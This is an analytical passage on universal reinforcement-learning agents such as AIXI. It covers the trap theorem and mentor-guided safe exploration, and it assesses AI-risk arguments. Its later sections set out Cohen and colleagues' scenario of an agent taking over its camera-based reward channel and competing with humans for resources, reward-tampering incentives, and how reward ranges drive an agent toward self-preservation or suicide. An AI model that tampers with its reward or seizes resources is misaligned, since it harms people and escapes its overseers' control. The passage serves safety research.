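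This definition of incapacitation fits an agent in a locked cell, but it also includes agents that are doing well. Suppose the cliff environment has a door to a room that gives a reward of 0.9 forever and contains no dangers. The No Heaven assumption holds, since 0.9 is less than 1. The agent does best to go through the door immediately, and after that its death is inaccessible. Under the theorem's definition this agent is incapacitated, though it has found the best outcome in its environment.

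Death can also become inaccessible because the world becomes safer. If the first jump is fatal with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on, an agent that jumps forever survives with probability 1/2. Each jump carries some risk, but the risks eventually fall below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so death is inaccessible by definition. Something similar would happen if the agent learned to make better and better parachutes.

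The theorem also holds for harmless events and for events that harm others. An agent that can type will eventually type any given sentence or lose the opportunity to, and the same applies to starting a fire in the laboratory where it runs. The theorem shows that these agents try everything indiscriminately, which is dangerous only if something within reach is both harmful and irreversible. One irreversible event may also prevent another. If one door leads to hell and another to the safe room, the agent may reach the safe room first, and the theorem does not give the probability of this.

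The real world seems to contain many irreversible harms and no obvious place safe from them, so for an agent with broad abilities, the harmless ways of satisfying the theorem are probably less likely than the harmful ones. This is a judgment about the world that the proof does not establish.

### Agents that explore even in heaven

Designers might avoid this result by violating the No Heaven assumption. If an agent already received the maximal reward forever, no environment could offer it more, so an optimal agent could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues reply that giving an agent such rewards, and building it to recognise them, would in effect freeze its policy.

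The paper adds that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, satisfy the Try Everything lemma even in heaven. BayesExp and Inq explore because they expect to learn something, and an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step can still have a lot to learn. Thompson sampling may draw an environment in which its current source of reward fails once in a billion steps and another action never fails. It then takes the other action.

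Cohen and colleagues also tested these agents in 10-by-10 grids where each cell was a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The dispensers of positive rewards were at least five moves from the start. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. But the grids were so dangerous that an agent entering five unknown cells had only a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of avoiding every trap. The experiment confirms that the agents do not avoid traps by themselves, but it does not show how long they would last in a world where fatal mistakes are rare.

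### Regret and the assumption of ergodicity

Researchers already knew that agents with low regret fall into traps. *Regret* is the total reward an agent can expect to lose compared with following the best policy from the first step. It is *sublinear* if the average loss per step goes to zero. Algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in ergodic Markov decision processes have to try unfamiliar actions, so they enter traps in processes that contain them.

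This is less surprising, because sublinear regret is a much stricter standard than asymptotic optimality. An agent in hell loses up to one unit of reward per step compared with an agent that never went there, so its regret grows linearly. Under asymptotic optimality, past losses don't count against the agent. Cohen and colleagues consider it a more substantial result that agents meeting even this weaker standard end up destroyed or incapacitated.

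Leike and colleagues proved that any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a *recoverable* environment, provided the discount weights are positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. An environment is recoverable if the value an agent loses from step $t$ on by following the worst policy for the first $t-1$ steps and then switching to the optimal one, rather than following the optimal policy throughout, tends to zero as $t$ grows.

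Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting, as did the effect of the 1,000-step punishment that deterred a Bayesian agent in an ergodic world. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an environment with such a punishment is not recoverable. With the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which give a growing horizon, the punishment removes about 39% of the agent's remaining value at step one million and about 5% at step 100 million.

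Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then leads to hell, where every reward is 0, while the other gives 0.05 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the normalized discounted values are 0.1 and 0.05, so the optimal agent chooses hell. Over 1,000 steps it gets a total reward of 1 instead of 50. The agent makes this choice because it discounts the future too heavily, not because it is curious.

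Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning avoids these problems by assuming ergodicity. Leike and colleagues remark that such assumptions hold only in the simplest applications. Cohen and colleagues go further. They argue that a wrong assumption usually reduces accuracy only slightly. For example, an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often works almost as well on real noise. But an algorithm that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically when a mistake can be permanent. They worry that the assumption has misled researchers about how agents should explore in dangerous environments.

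They also argue that safe exploration is a fundamental problem because their theorem covers every computable environment. If it held only for fully observable processes with finitely many states, one could hope that the problem would disappear as AI improved, as one may hope that self-driving car crashes will.

The assumption still has a good defence, because people can make it true. Cohen and colleagues compare an agent to a child whose parents keep its surroundings nearly ergodic. The child may break an arm but not its neck, and by the time it grows up it should know which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A simulator that resets after every crash does the same for a driving program.

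But this defence does not work for asymptotically optimal agents. Suppose an agent trains for ten million steps in a simulator, where jumping from a cliff is never rewarded, and then acts in the real world. In some computable environment, jumping is rewarded only outside the simulator, and a strongly optimal agent has to do well in that environment too. It therefore keeps jumping from time to time, whereas the grown-up child stops because it trusts what it has learned.

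### Why stopping can be the sensible choice

AIXI also stops exploring, which looked like a defect in the previous section. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to decide, based on its prior and experience, that further exploration is not worth the risk.

One can calculate when a Bayesian agent should take such a risk. Suppose $\alpha$ pays 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$. A single try of $\beta$ pays 1 forever with probability $p$ if the agent survives, and otherwise pays 0 once, after which the agent returns to $\alpha$. If the try is fatal with probability $d$, its value is

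$$(1-d)\,(0.45 + 0.55\,p).$$

With no risk of death, trying is worthwhile if $p$ is above 9.1%. With a 1% risk, $p$ has to be above 10%, and with a 50% risk no probability of success is high enough. A strongly optimal agent in a world like this keeps trying even when $p$ is one in a million and $d$ is 50%.

But AIXI's caution depends on its prior, and some universal priors would make it confident that jumping is safe. AIXI also does not avoid choices just because they are irreversible. If it believes a door is more likely to lead to heaven than to hell, and the alternative gives little reward, it goes through.

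The paper recounts how one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something enormous all his life. An agent faces the same problem when two computable environments behave identically until it jumps. In one, the jump kills it, and in the other, it can fly from then on. The agent cannot learn which environment it is in without jumping.

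An agent guaranteed to be optimal in the limit in both environments must eventually jump, because otherwise it would fall short forever in the environment where it can fly. In the other environment the jump kills it, but it still satisfies the guarantee because no dead agent could do better. An agent that never jumps is optimal in the deadly environment but not in the one where it could fly. Avoiding this choice requires ruling out one of the environments in advance or learning which one is real from someone other than the agent.

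## The view that guarantees should be relative to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues respond to the trap theorem by giving the agent a mentor, so that it can ask about a danger instead of testing it, as a boy can ask whether he could fly instead of jumping to find out. They don't require asymptotic optimality. They ask only that the agent eventually do at least as well as the mentor, which could be a pilot, a surgeon or an existing program that people already consider safe. The mentor can be far from optimal, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the disasters they fear from reckless exploration.

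An agent that always let the mentor act would trivially meet this standard, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and never do better than the mentor. Cohen and colleagues therefore also require that the probability of handing over control go to zero.

### How Mentee decides when to ask

Their agent, Mentee, is a Bayesian agent like AIXI, but it has a prior over the policies the mentor might be following as well as one over all computable environments. Both priors must have finite entropy and give the truth a positive weight. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that is best under its current beliefs, as AIXI would, or *defers*, letting the mentor choose the action. Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only after steps on which the mentor acted.

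The probability of deferring at step $t$ depends on how much Mentee expects to learn:

$$p_t = \sum_{m \geq 1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps, and $\eta$ is a constant. This information can be about the environment or the mentor. The weights add up to 1, so $p_t$ is at most 1. The rule resembles Inq's, but Inq follows the most informative plan it can find, while Mentee learns from whatever the mentor does.

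Suppose Mentee again gives weight 10/11 to an environment where $\beta$ leads to hell and 1/11 to one where $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever, and is sure that the mentor tosses a coin to choose between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Trying $\beta$ has an expected information gain of 0.30, so deferring for one step has half that, 0.15. With $\eta = 1$, the $m = 1$ term alone gives Mentee a 7.6% chance of deferring, even though it thinks there is a 45% chance that the mentor would then send it to hell. The chance of deferring doesn't depend on the danger, so only the mentor's judgment makes the exploration safe.

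A forced learning phase, as proposed for AIXI, can end before an environment starts punishing departures from $\pi$. If Mentee thinks the mentor might depart from $\pi$, it would begin to ask the mentor at around the step when the punishment starts, because its hypotheses disagree at that point.

### Why Mentee stops asking and still keeps up

Both of the main theorems assume a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Theorem 3 is that $p_t \to 0$ with probability 1. Theorem 4 is that, also with probability 1,

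$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \Big(V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big) \geq 0$$

The probability that Mentee defers tends to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. Suppose that, for some $m$, the terms of the sum for $m$-step stretches were above a number $\varepsilon > 0$ at infinitely many steps. Each time, Mentee would expect to gain at least $m\varepsilon/\eta$ in information from $m$ steps with the mentor, and it would complete all $m$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon^m$. Its total expected information gain would then be infinite, but this total cannot exceed the entropy of its priors.

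The proof also gives a rough limit on how much the agent asks the mentor. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true environment multiplied by that of the mentor's true policy. For $m = 1$, the expected sum of the term's squares is at most $\eta \cdot \text{entropy}/(2w)$. With $\eta = 1$, an entropy of 10 and $w = 1/100$, the bound is 500, so the term exceeds 0.1 on at most 50,000 steps in expectation.

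Theorem 4 holds because Mentee comes to estimate the values of both the mentor's policy and its own correctly. Its estimate for the mentor's policy is correct once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, and its estimate for its own policy becomes correct, as any Bayesian agent's does. Since Mentee follows the policy with the highest estimate, that policy's true value can be at most 0.02 below the mentor's if both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth.

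In the earlier example where $\beta$ starts to give a reward of 1 only at step 1,000, a Bayesian agent gives up on $\beta$ early and gets 0.5 from $\alpha$ forever. A mentor who takes $\beta$ one time in ten gets 0.55 on average after step 1,000, so Mentee must eventually get at least 0.55 on average. It can only do that by taking $\beta$, and in this small class of environments a single reward of 1 shows that $\beta$ will always give 1. Mentee then gets 1 at every step, which is more than the theorem guarantees.

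These theorems hold for every reference machine, as long as the priors have finite entropy. A dogmatic prior therefore cannot keep Mentee performing worse than its mentor forever. But the argument requires that the environment's response depend on the action and not on who chose it. If Mentee could believe that $\beta$ was safe for the mentor and fatal for itself, watching the mentor take $\beta$ would not convince it that $\beta$ was safe for itself.

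### How Mentee can still destroy itself

Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, a wrong generalisation can still lead to its destruction.

Suppose the mentor always takes $\alpha$, which gives a reward of 0.5, and Mentee assigns weight 0.6 to the hypothesis that $\beta$ leads to heaven and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it leads to hell. Under these beliefs, $\beta$ has an expected value of 0.6, so Mentee takes it as soon as it acts for itself. If $\beta$ leads to hell, Mentee gets a reward of 0 forever.

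The mentor may have avoided $\beta$ because it knew $\beta$ was dangerous. Mentee cannot infer this, because its prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. Even if the mentor passes up $\beta$ a thousand times, Mentee learns that the mentor prefers $\alpha$ but learns nothing about where $\beta$ leads.

Theorem 4 holds in this example too, because it compares what Mentee earns with what the mentor would earn from Mentee's current position, and in hell the mentor would also get 0. Like asymptotic optimality, this standard ignores past losses. But it does not force an agent to try everything, so Mentee takes fatal risks only if they look best given its beliefs or if its mentor takes them.

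If the mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the agent act by itself and have the mentor block those actions, which disrupts a successful agent less. They doubt that this is possible in many complex environments. A mentor might never take some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when the agent begins it.

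### A test with a mentor who knows the traps

Mentee was also tested in the 10-by-10 grids where BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all fell into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the other three agents and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The published results come from a single random seed, though Cohen and colleagues report that several other seeds gave similar results. Deferring sometimes hurt Mentee, because the mentor led it away from a reward dispenser and it was slow to find its way back.

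The test favoured Mentee in three ways. The mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger. It didn't try to find rewards, so it was easy to beat. And Mentee's prior gave every unknown cell a one in four chance of being a trap. With a loss of 30 per step against a reward of at most 1, this prior gave Mentee good reason to avoid unknown cells when acting for itself. The test therefore shows that a mentor can make exploration safe, but it provides little evidence about the remaining risk from an agent that is wrongly confident.

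### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

An agent can remove much of this risk if it treats the mentor's choices as evidence about danger. Kosoy (2019) did this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* for a much smaller class of environments and got a stronger guarantee. The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which pairs a finite-state Markov decision process with a policy the mentor might be following in it. On any step, the agent can act itself or delegate the action to the mentor.

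The advisor must be *$\varepsilon$-sane*. In every state, it takes only actions that do not reduce the best achievable long-run value, so it never enters a trap, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped the theory's earlier requirement that the advisor choose the optimal action more often than any other.

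The agent uses Thompson sampling to choose which hypothesis to act on. It takes an action itself if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Without this rule, a tiny suspicion of a trap would make it delegate for a very long time.

In the example where Mentee died, this agent would not take $\beta$ on its own while it still thought $\beta$ might lead to hell, because a sane advisor would never take $\beta$ if it did. The fact that the advisor does not take $\beta$ is also evidence. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the advisor has passed up $\beta$ in 100 delegations, the weight of the hypothesis that $\beta$ leads to heaven falls from 60% to less than 1%.

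Each delegation gives the agent at least a certain amount of information, and the agent starts with an uncertainty of at most $\ln N$, so it can delegate only a limited number of times. Kosoy proved that the agent's regret, as a share of the total discounted value, is at most a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and that the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises by the same factor. Regret includes losses from the first step onward, so an agent that entered hell could not meet this bound.

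Delegating every action would not achieve this. If no action is dangerous, an advisor who chooses at random is $\varepsilon$-sane, and always following such an advisor loses a fixed share of the reward.

The bound is weak at realistic horizons. It grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the horizon must exceed 30 million steps before the bound drops below 1, the largest possible regret. Also, no single agent works for all horizons, because any fixed threshold for discarding hypotheses leaves a fixed chance of discarding the true one, and an agent that enters a trap loses more reward the longer the horizon is. The designer therefore has to set the threshold for a particular $\gamma$.

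### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent can rely on returning to the same states, but a robot in the real world never sees exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent rely on similar states instead. At each of $T$ steps the agent sees an input of $n$ numbers and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, but it aims to survive all $T$ steps nearly as often as the mentor would.

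Their main assumption is *local generalization*. If the agent takes the action that the mentor chose for a nearby input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the inputs. A doctor might treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray the same way. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would hold only if the description of the inputs placed the two spots far apart.

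Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with no pattern across sections. With $L = 1$, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action for at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving is about 0.001%.

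The situation improves if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, and the agent knows this class. One example is the class of rules that choose one action below some threshold and the other above it, provided the inputs are not concentrated too heavily on a few values. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's choice. It asks for help if the mentor, when asked, has never chosen the predicted action for a sufficiently similar input. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As $T$ grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe over the *whole* run and the rate of asking go to zero.

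That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world where its actions have lasting effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, in Markov decision processes with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret is almost $T$, whereas Mentee's standard would count this as a success.

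The proof extends local generalization to the agent's next state. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance $\varepsilon$, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose $n = 1$, $L = 1$ and $T = 10^6$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent takes a wrong action about 32 times, and each one changes the probabilities by at most 0.001. The chance that mistakes ever lead it away from the states the mentor would have reached is about 3%, so it loses about 3% of the reward. It also asks for help on about 3% of steps.

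These figures get much worse with more dimensions, because covering a space with many dimensions takes many more questions. For $n = 10$, the same calculation gives a loss of about half the reward and help on about half of the steps, and it takes $10^{44}$ steps to bring either down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody knows how to build one. They suggest that starting the agent with a set of examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

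| Approach | Environments | The mentor | Guarantee, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | All computable ones, with a bounded horizon | Has a policy to which the prior gives positive weight | At least the mentor's value in the limit, from the agent's current position |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finitely many Markov decision processes with finitely many states | Never enters traps, and takes an optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$ | Regret against the best policy of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, with $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ delegations |
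| Asking for help to avoid catastrophe | Inputs described by $n$ numbers | Has a policy from a known, learnable class, with local generalization | Extra risk of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, with $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions |
| Asking for help to earn reward | Markov decision processes with infinitely many states | The same | Total regret against the mentor of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, with as many questions |

### What the mentor never tries

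Unlike asymptotic optimality, a standard relative to a mentor depends on who the mentor is. If a mentor earns 0.2 where 1 is available, an agent that earns 0.2 meets the standard. Someone has to choose the mentor, much as someone had to choose the reference machine.

Choosing a mentor is probably easier than choosing a prior. People can look at a pilot's record, whereas nobody can compute what AIXI would do with a given prior. But a record only covers situations that the pilot has met, and an agent may get into situations that the pilot would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the agent close to the mentor's course, but Mentee has no such limit.

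None of these agents is guaranteed to find something good that the mentor never tries. Mentee may find it if its prior is optimistic enough, but that optimism can also get it killed. Kosoy's assumption requires the advisor to take an optimal action now and then, and the bound on regret grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$, so an advisor who does this 10,000 times less often makes the bound about ten times larger. If the advisor never takes an optimal action, the theorem does not apply. The agents of Plaut and colleagues learn only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so they cannot discover that the mentor is wrong.

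If jumping from a cliff let the agent fly, and no mentor ever jumped, all of these agents might never learn this, and their guarantees would still hold. There may be a standard that is stronger than matching a mentor but not strong enough to doom the agent. Cohen and colleagues knew of no agent that met such a standard in general computable environments, and they proposed finding one as a research problem.

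Plaut and colleagues suggest looking for ways to learn caution without a mentor. Someone who survives food poisoning, for example, may be more careful about food afterwards. Their model does not include such warnings, because the agent learns only by asking the mentor. An agent that used them would need some reason to expect fatal mistakes to resemble the ones it has survived.

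## What safety arguments can take from universal agents

Several arguments about advanced AI work out what AIXI or a similar agent would do and conclude that other very capable agents would do the same. The theorems about priors suggest checking whether another universal prior would make the ideal agent do the opposite. If it would, the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect a prior that leads to the predicted behavior.

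### AIXI as the upper end of intelligence

*From AGI to ASI* ranks machines by their Legg–Hutter scores, with superintelligence far above human-level AI and AIXI at the top. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The paper uses AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence, alongside forecasts that extrapolate from today's systems.

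It is fairly open about the prior. It describes AIXI as optimal under the universal prior and mentions a different reference machine as a way to favour environments more like our own. But it also calls the weights $2^{-K}$ "not an arbitrary choice" and repeats the usual reason for not worrying about the choice of machine, which is that an interpreter has a fixed length. It allows that this choice may matter in practice.

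The argument about short interpreters works for predictors but not for agents. A machine with a four-bit interpreter for an ordinary language can still make AIXI follow one useless policy forever. The only result that holds for every machine is that AIXI gets the top score on its own machine. That is true by definition, so it doesn't tell us what a system near the top of the scale can do. With a dogmatic prior for "do nothing", a system that does nothing scores near the top.

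According to the paper, a specialised algorithm such as a large neural network may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI is supposed to win eventually as the set grows towards all computable tasks, provided it has seen the same training data. This holds only if the benchmarks are weighted by AIXI's prior. Even in the toy class of two environments, an examiner ranks another learner above the agent if the examiner's weights differ enough from the agent's.

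The theory's implications for prediction are more robust. On any machine, a universal predictor makes at most a fixed number of extra errors, so the claim that no system can learn to predict much faster is a meaningful limit once the data are long compared with the interpreter. The paper's other limits on superintelligence, such as the speed of light and the halting problem, do not depend on a prior, but they also do not come from AIXI.

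### What it means to approach AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* expects ever more powerful systems to approximate AIXI from below. Whether this is possible depends on how far AIXI is from being computable, which logicians measure with the *arithmetical hierarchy*. At its lowest level, written $\Delta^0_1$, a program gives the answer and stops. The next level, $\Delta^0_2$, contains the limit-computable problems, for which a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. One example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever halts. One can guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. At $\Delta^0_3$, even producing the guesses may require a device that solves the halting problem.

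Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable, so no algorithm that keeps revising its answer is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's actions. According to Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI may be as hard as $\Delta^0_3$.

The difficulty comes from ties between actions. With more computation, a program gets better estimates of what each action is worth in the mixture. If two actions are worth 0.5 and 0.4, the estimates eventually show which is better. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing forever, so the program never settles on one.

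The problem disappears if the agent accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and let the program keep its current choice until the estimate for another action is higher by 0.005. For two actions of equal value, the estimates eventually differ by less than this, so the program stops switching between them. Leike and Hutter showed that an $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable.

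Better systems can therefore approach a near-optimal AIXI, but perhaps not AIXI itself, and there is no guarantee of how fast. A near-optimal agent may also act differently from AIXI. If AIXI prefers an action by only 0.001, an agent that is optimal to within 0.01 may choose another. A safety argument about agents that are optimal to within $\varepsilon$ has to show that the predicted behaviour is better for the agent than the alternatives by more than $\varepsilon$. Approximation does not help with bad priors, because a dogmatic prior typically makes the gap between the policy it favours and the alternatives much larger than $\varepsilon$.

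### Agents that take control of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from rewards cannot separate the reward signal from what the signal represents. In an article on the news site The Decoder, they give the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

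The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. On the *intended* hypothesis, the reward is the number on the box. On the *channel* hypothesis, it is whatever number the camera sees. Both predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will then get a reward of 1, because the reward comes through the camera.

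From then on, the agent does best by controlling the camera and making sure nobody ever takes the card away. More energy and other resources always make this slightly more certain, so the agent competes with people for them. The article concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table shows what happens to each assumption if the agent has a dogmatic prior for some harmless policy, and lists other ways it might fail, mostly from the essay.

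| Assumption | With a dogmatic prior for a harmless policy | Other ways it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | Holds, since every computable environment has some weight | The agent never asks where its reward comes from |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Holds, since it is Bayes-optimal | It is built to be pessimistic, or to choose among actions that a person might take |
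| 3. It has no large bias against the channel hypothesis | Can hold, since the odds between the two hypotheses need not change | It has only ever seen a chessboard |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap according to both | Fails, since the test departs from the policy | It cares only about the near future |
| 5. What we cannot rule out in theory is probably possible for an agent with enough options | Unaffected, since this is about the world | A sealed room holds the agent and its operator until the task ends |
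| 6. It beats weaker agents whenever winning is possible | Fails if the policy never competes | None that Cohen thinks likely |

The numbers show how much depends on assumptions 3 and 4. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 at every step by doing its job. Testing the camera takes one step without reward. Afterwards the agent gets 1 forever if the channel hypothesis is true, and otherwise goes back to earning 0.8. If the channel hypothesis has weight $p$, testing is better than working when

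$$\gamma\,\big(p + 0.8(1-p)\big) > 0.8$$

If the channel hypothesis takes $b$ more bits to describe than the intended one and there are no others, its weight is $2^{-b}/(1+2^{-b})$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Weight needed for the test | Extra bits the channel hypothesis may have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.0% | 4 |
| 0.999 | 0.40% | 7 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0004% | 17 |

Patient agents are therefore much more likely to run the test, which supports the argument, since people will want agents that plan far ahead. But each tenfold increase in the horizon makes up for only about three extra bits. Changing the reference machine can add or remove hundreds of bits, so a universal agent with an arbitrary machine may or may not run the test.

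Experience does not correct the prior here, because both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it does its job. Their odds after a million steps are the same as at the start. A dogmatic prior for doing the job, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, prevents the test however patient the agent is. A dogmatic prior for seizing the camera would instead make AIXI seize it.

Cohen defends assumption 3 by arguing that an agent that rejected the channel hypothesis out of hand would probably reject many other reasonable hypotheses too, and would then perform badly. This is a good reason to doubt that competent agents have crude biases, but it does not cover every case, because a prior can be dogmatic about a very good policy. If $\pi$ does the job well and never touches the camera, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for $\pi$ also does the job well, and no test of how well it does the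 job would reveal the dogma. But to build this agent on purpose, someone would already need a program for $\pi$, and could run that instead.

The conclusion depends less on the prior if the agent is asymptotically optimal. If controlling the camera gives the highest value available, such an agent's value must approach what it would get by controlling the camera, whatever its prior, unless it can no longer reach the camera. The argument therefore holds for Inq under any prior that meets Inq's conditions, but for AIXI it depends on the prior's weights.

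*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning (2019)* reaches a similar conclusion using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from each decision or event to the things it affects. If the agent's actions can affect the program that computes its reward, it may have an incentive to change that program. One of the paper's examples is a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centre of rats' brains. This analysis needs no prior over programs. But an incentive in this sense means only that changing the program would increase the agent's reward, and the agent acts on it only if it gives enough weight to a hypothesis that correctly predicts this.

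Cohen assigns deliberately optimistic probabilities to the assumptions failing. He gives a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of extremely advanced agents, a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%, and a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every such agent. These figures assume that at least ten groups run such agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. After adding up these and other ways to survive, such as well-enforced laws, he estimates the risk of catastrophe at 39% or more. The figures are his judgments and could not be derived from theorems about universal agents.

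### Agents that seek or avoid their own death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a technical quirk of AIXI to study how it would treat its own death. The environments in AIXI's mixture may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than 1. They read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies:

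$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If the possible percepts after an action have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the agent receives no percept with probability 0.1. This counts as death because the policy needs a new percept to choose another action, so the interaction ends.

Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximises value, dying, in the sense of receiving no more percepts, is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The value is a sum over the percepts that might arrive, so a future without percepts adds nothing to it, even if the agent isn't programmed with any idea of death.

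Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it can, because the reward for death stays at zero even if the designers change the others. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 0.6 but has a 1% chance of killing the agent each time. A third action is certain to kill it.

| Rewards for the safe and the risky action | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk | Value of death | Best choice |
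|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0 | Take the risk |
| 10.5 and 10.6 | 10.50 | 9.63 | 0 | Play safe |
| −0.5 and −0.4 | −0.50 | −0.36 | 0 | Die at once |

The extra reward for the risky action is always 0.1. Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases in general for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent never chooses certain death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. They describe the reward range as a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself. Designers who want to control this drive directly can add an explicit death state and choose its reward.

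AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment with a 1% risk of death at every step and to an otherwise identical safe one. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe environment. After 500 steps, the odds of the risky environment have fallen to $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007 to 1, and the agent estimates its risk of dying at the next step at about 1 in 15,000. If the risky environment is the true one, the risk is still 1 in 100, and fewer than 1% of such agents would have survived long enough to make this estimate.

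The agent sees only evidence against the risky environment, because the only evidence for it would be the agent's own death, from which it cannot learn. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk goes to zero along the path it follows, whatever the true risk is. So the more danger it survives, the more its behaviour departs from that of an agent that knows the true risk.

This applies only to actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, if walking on a path is safe and jumping from a cliff is fatal, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping and may still believe that it could die.

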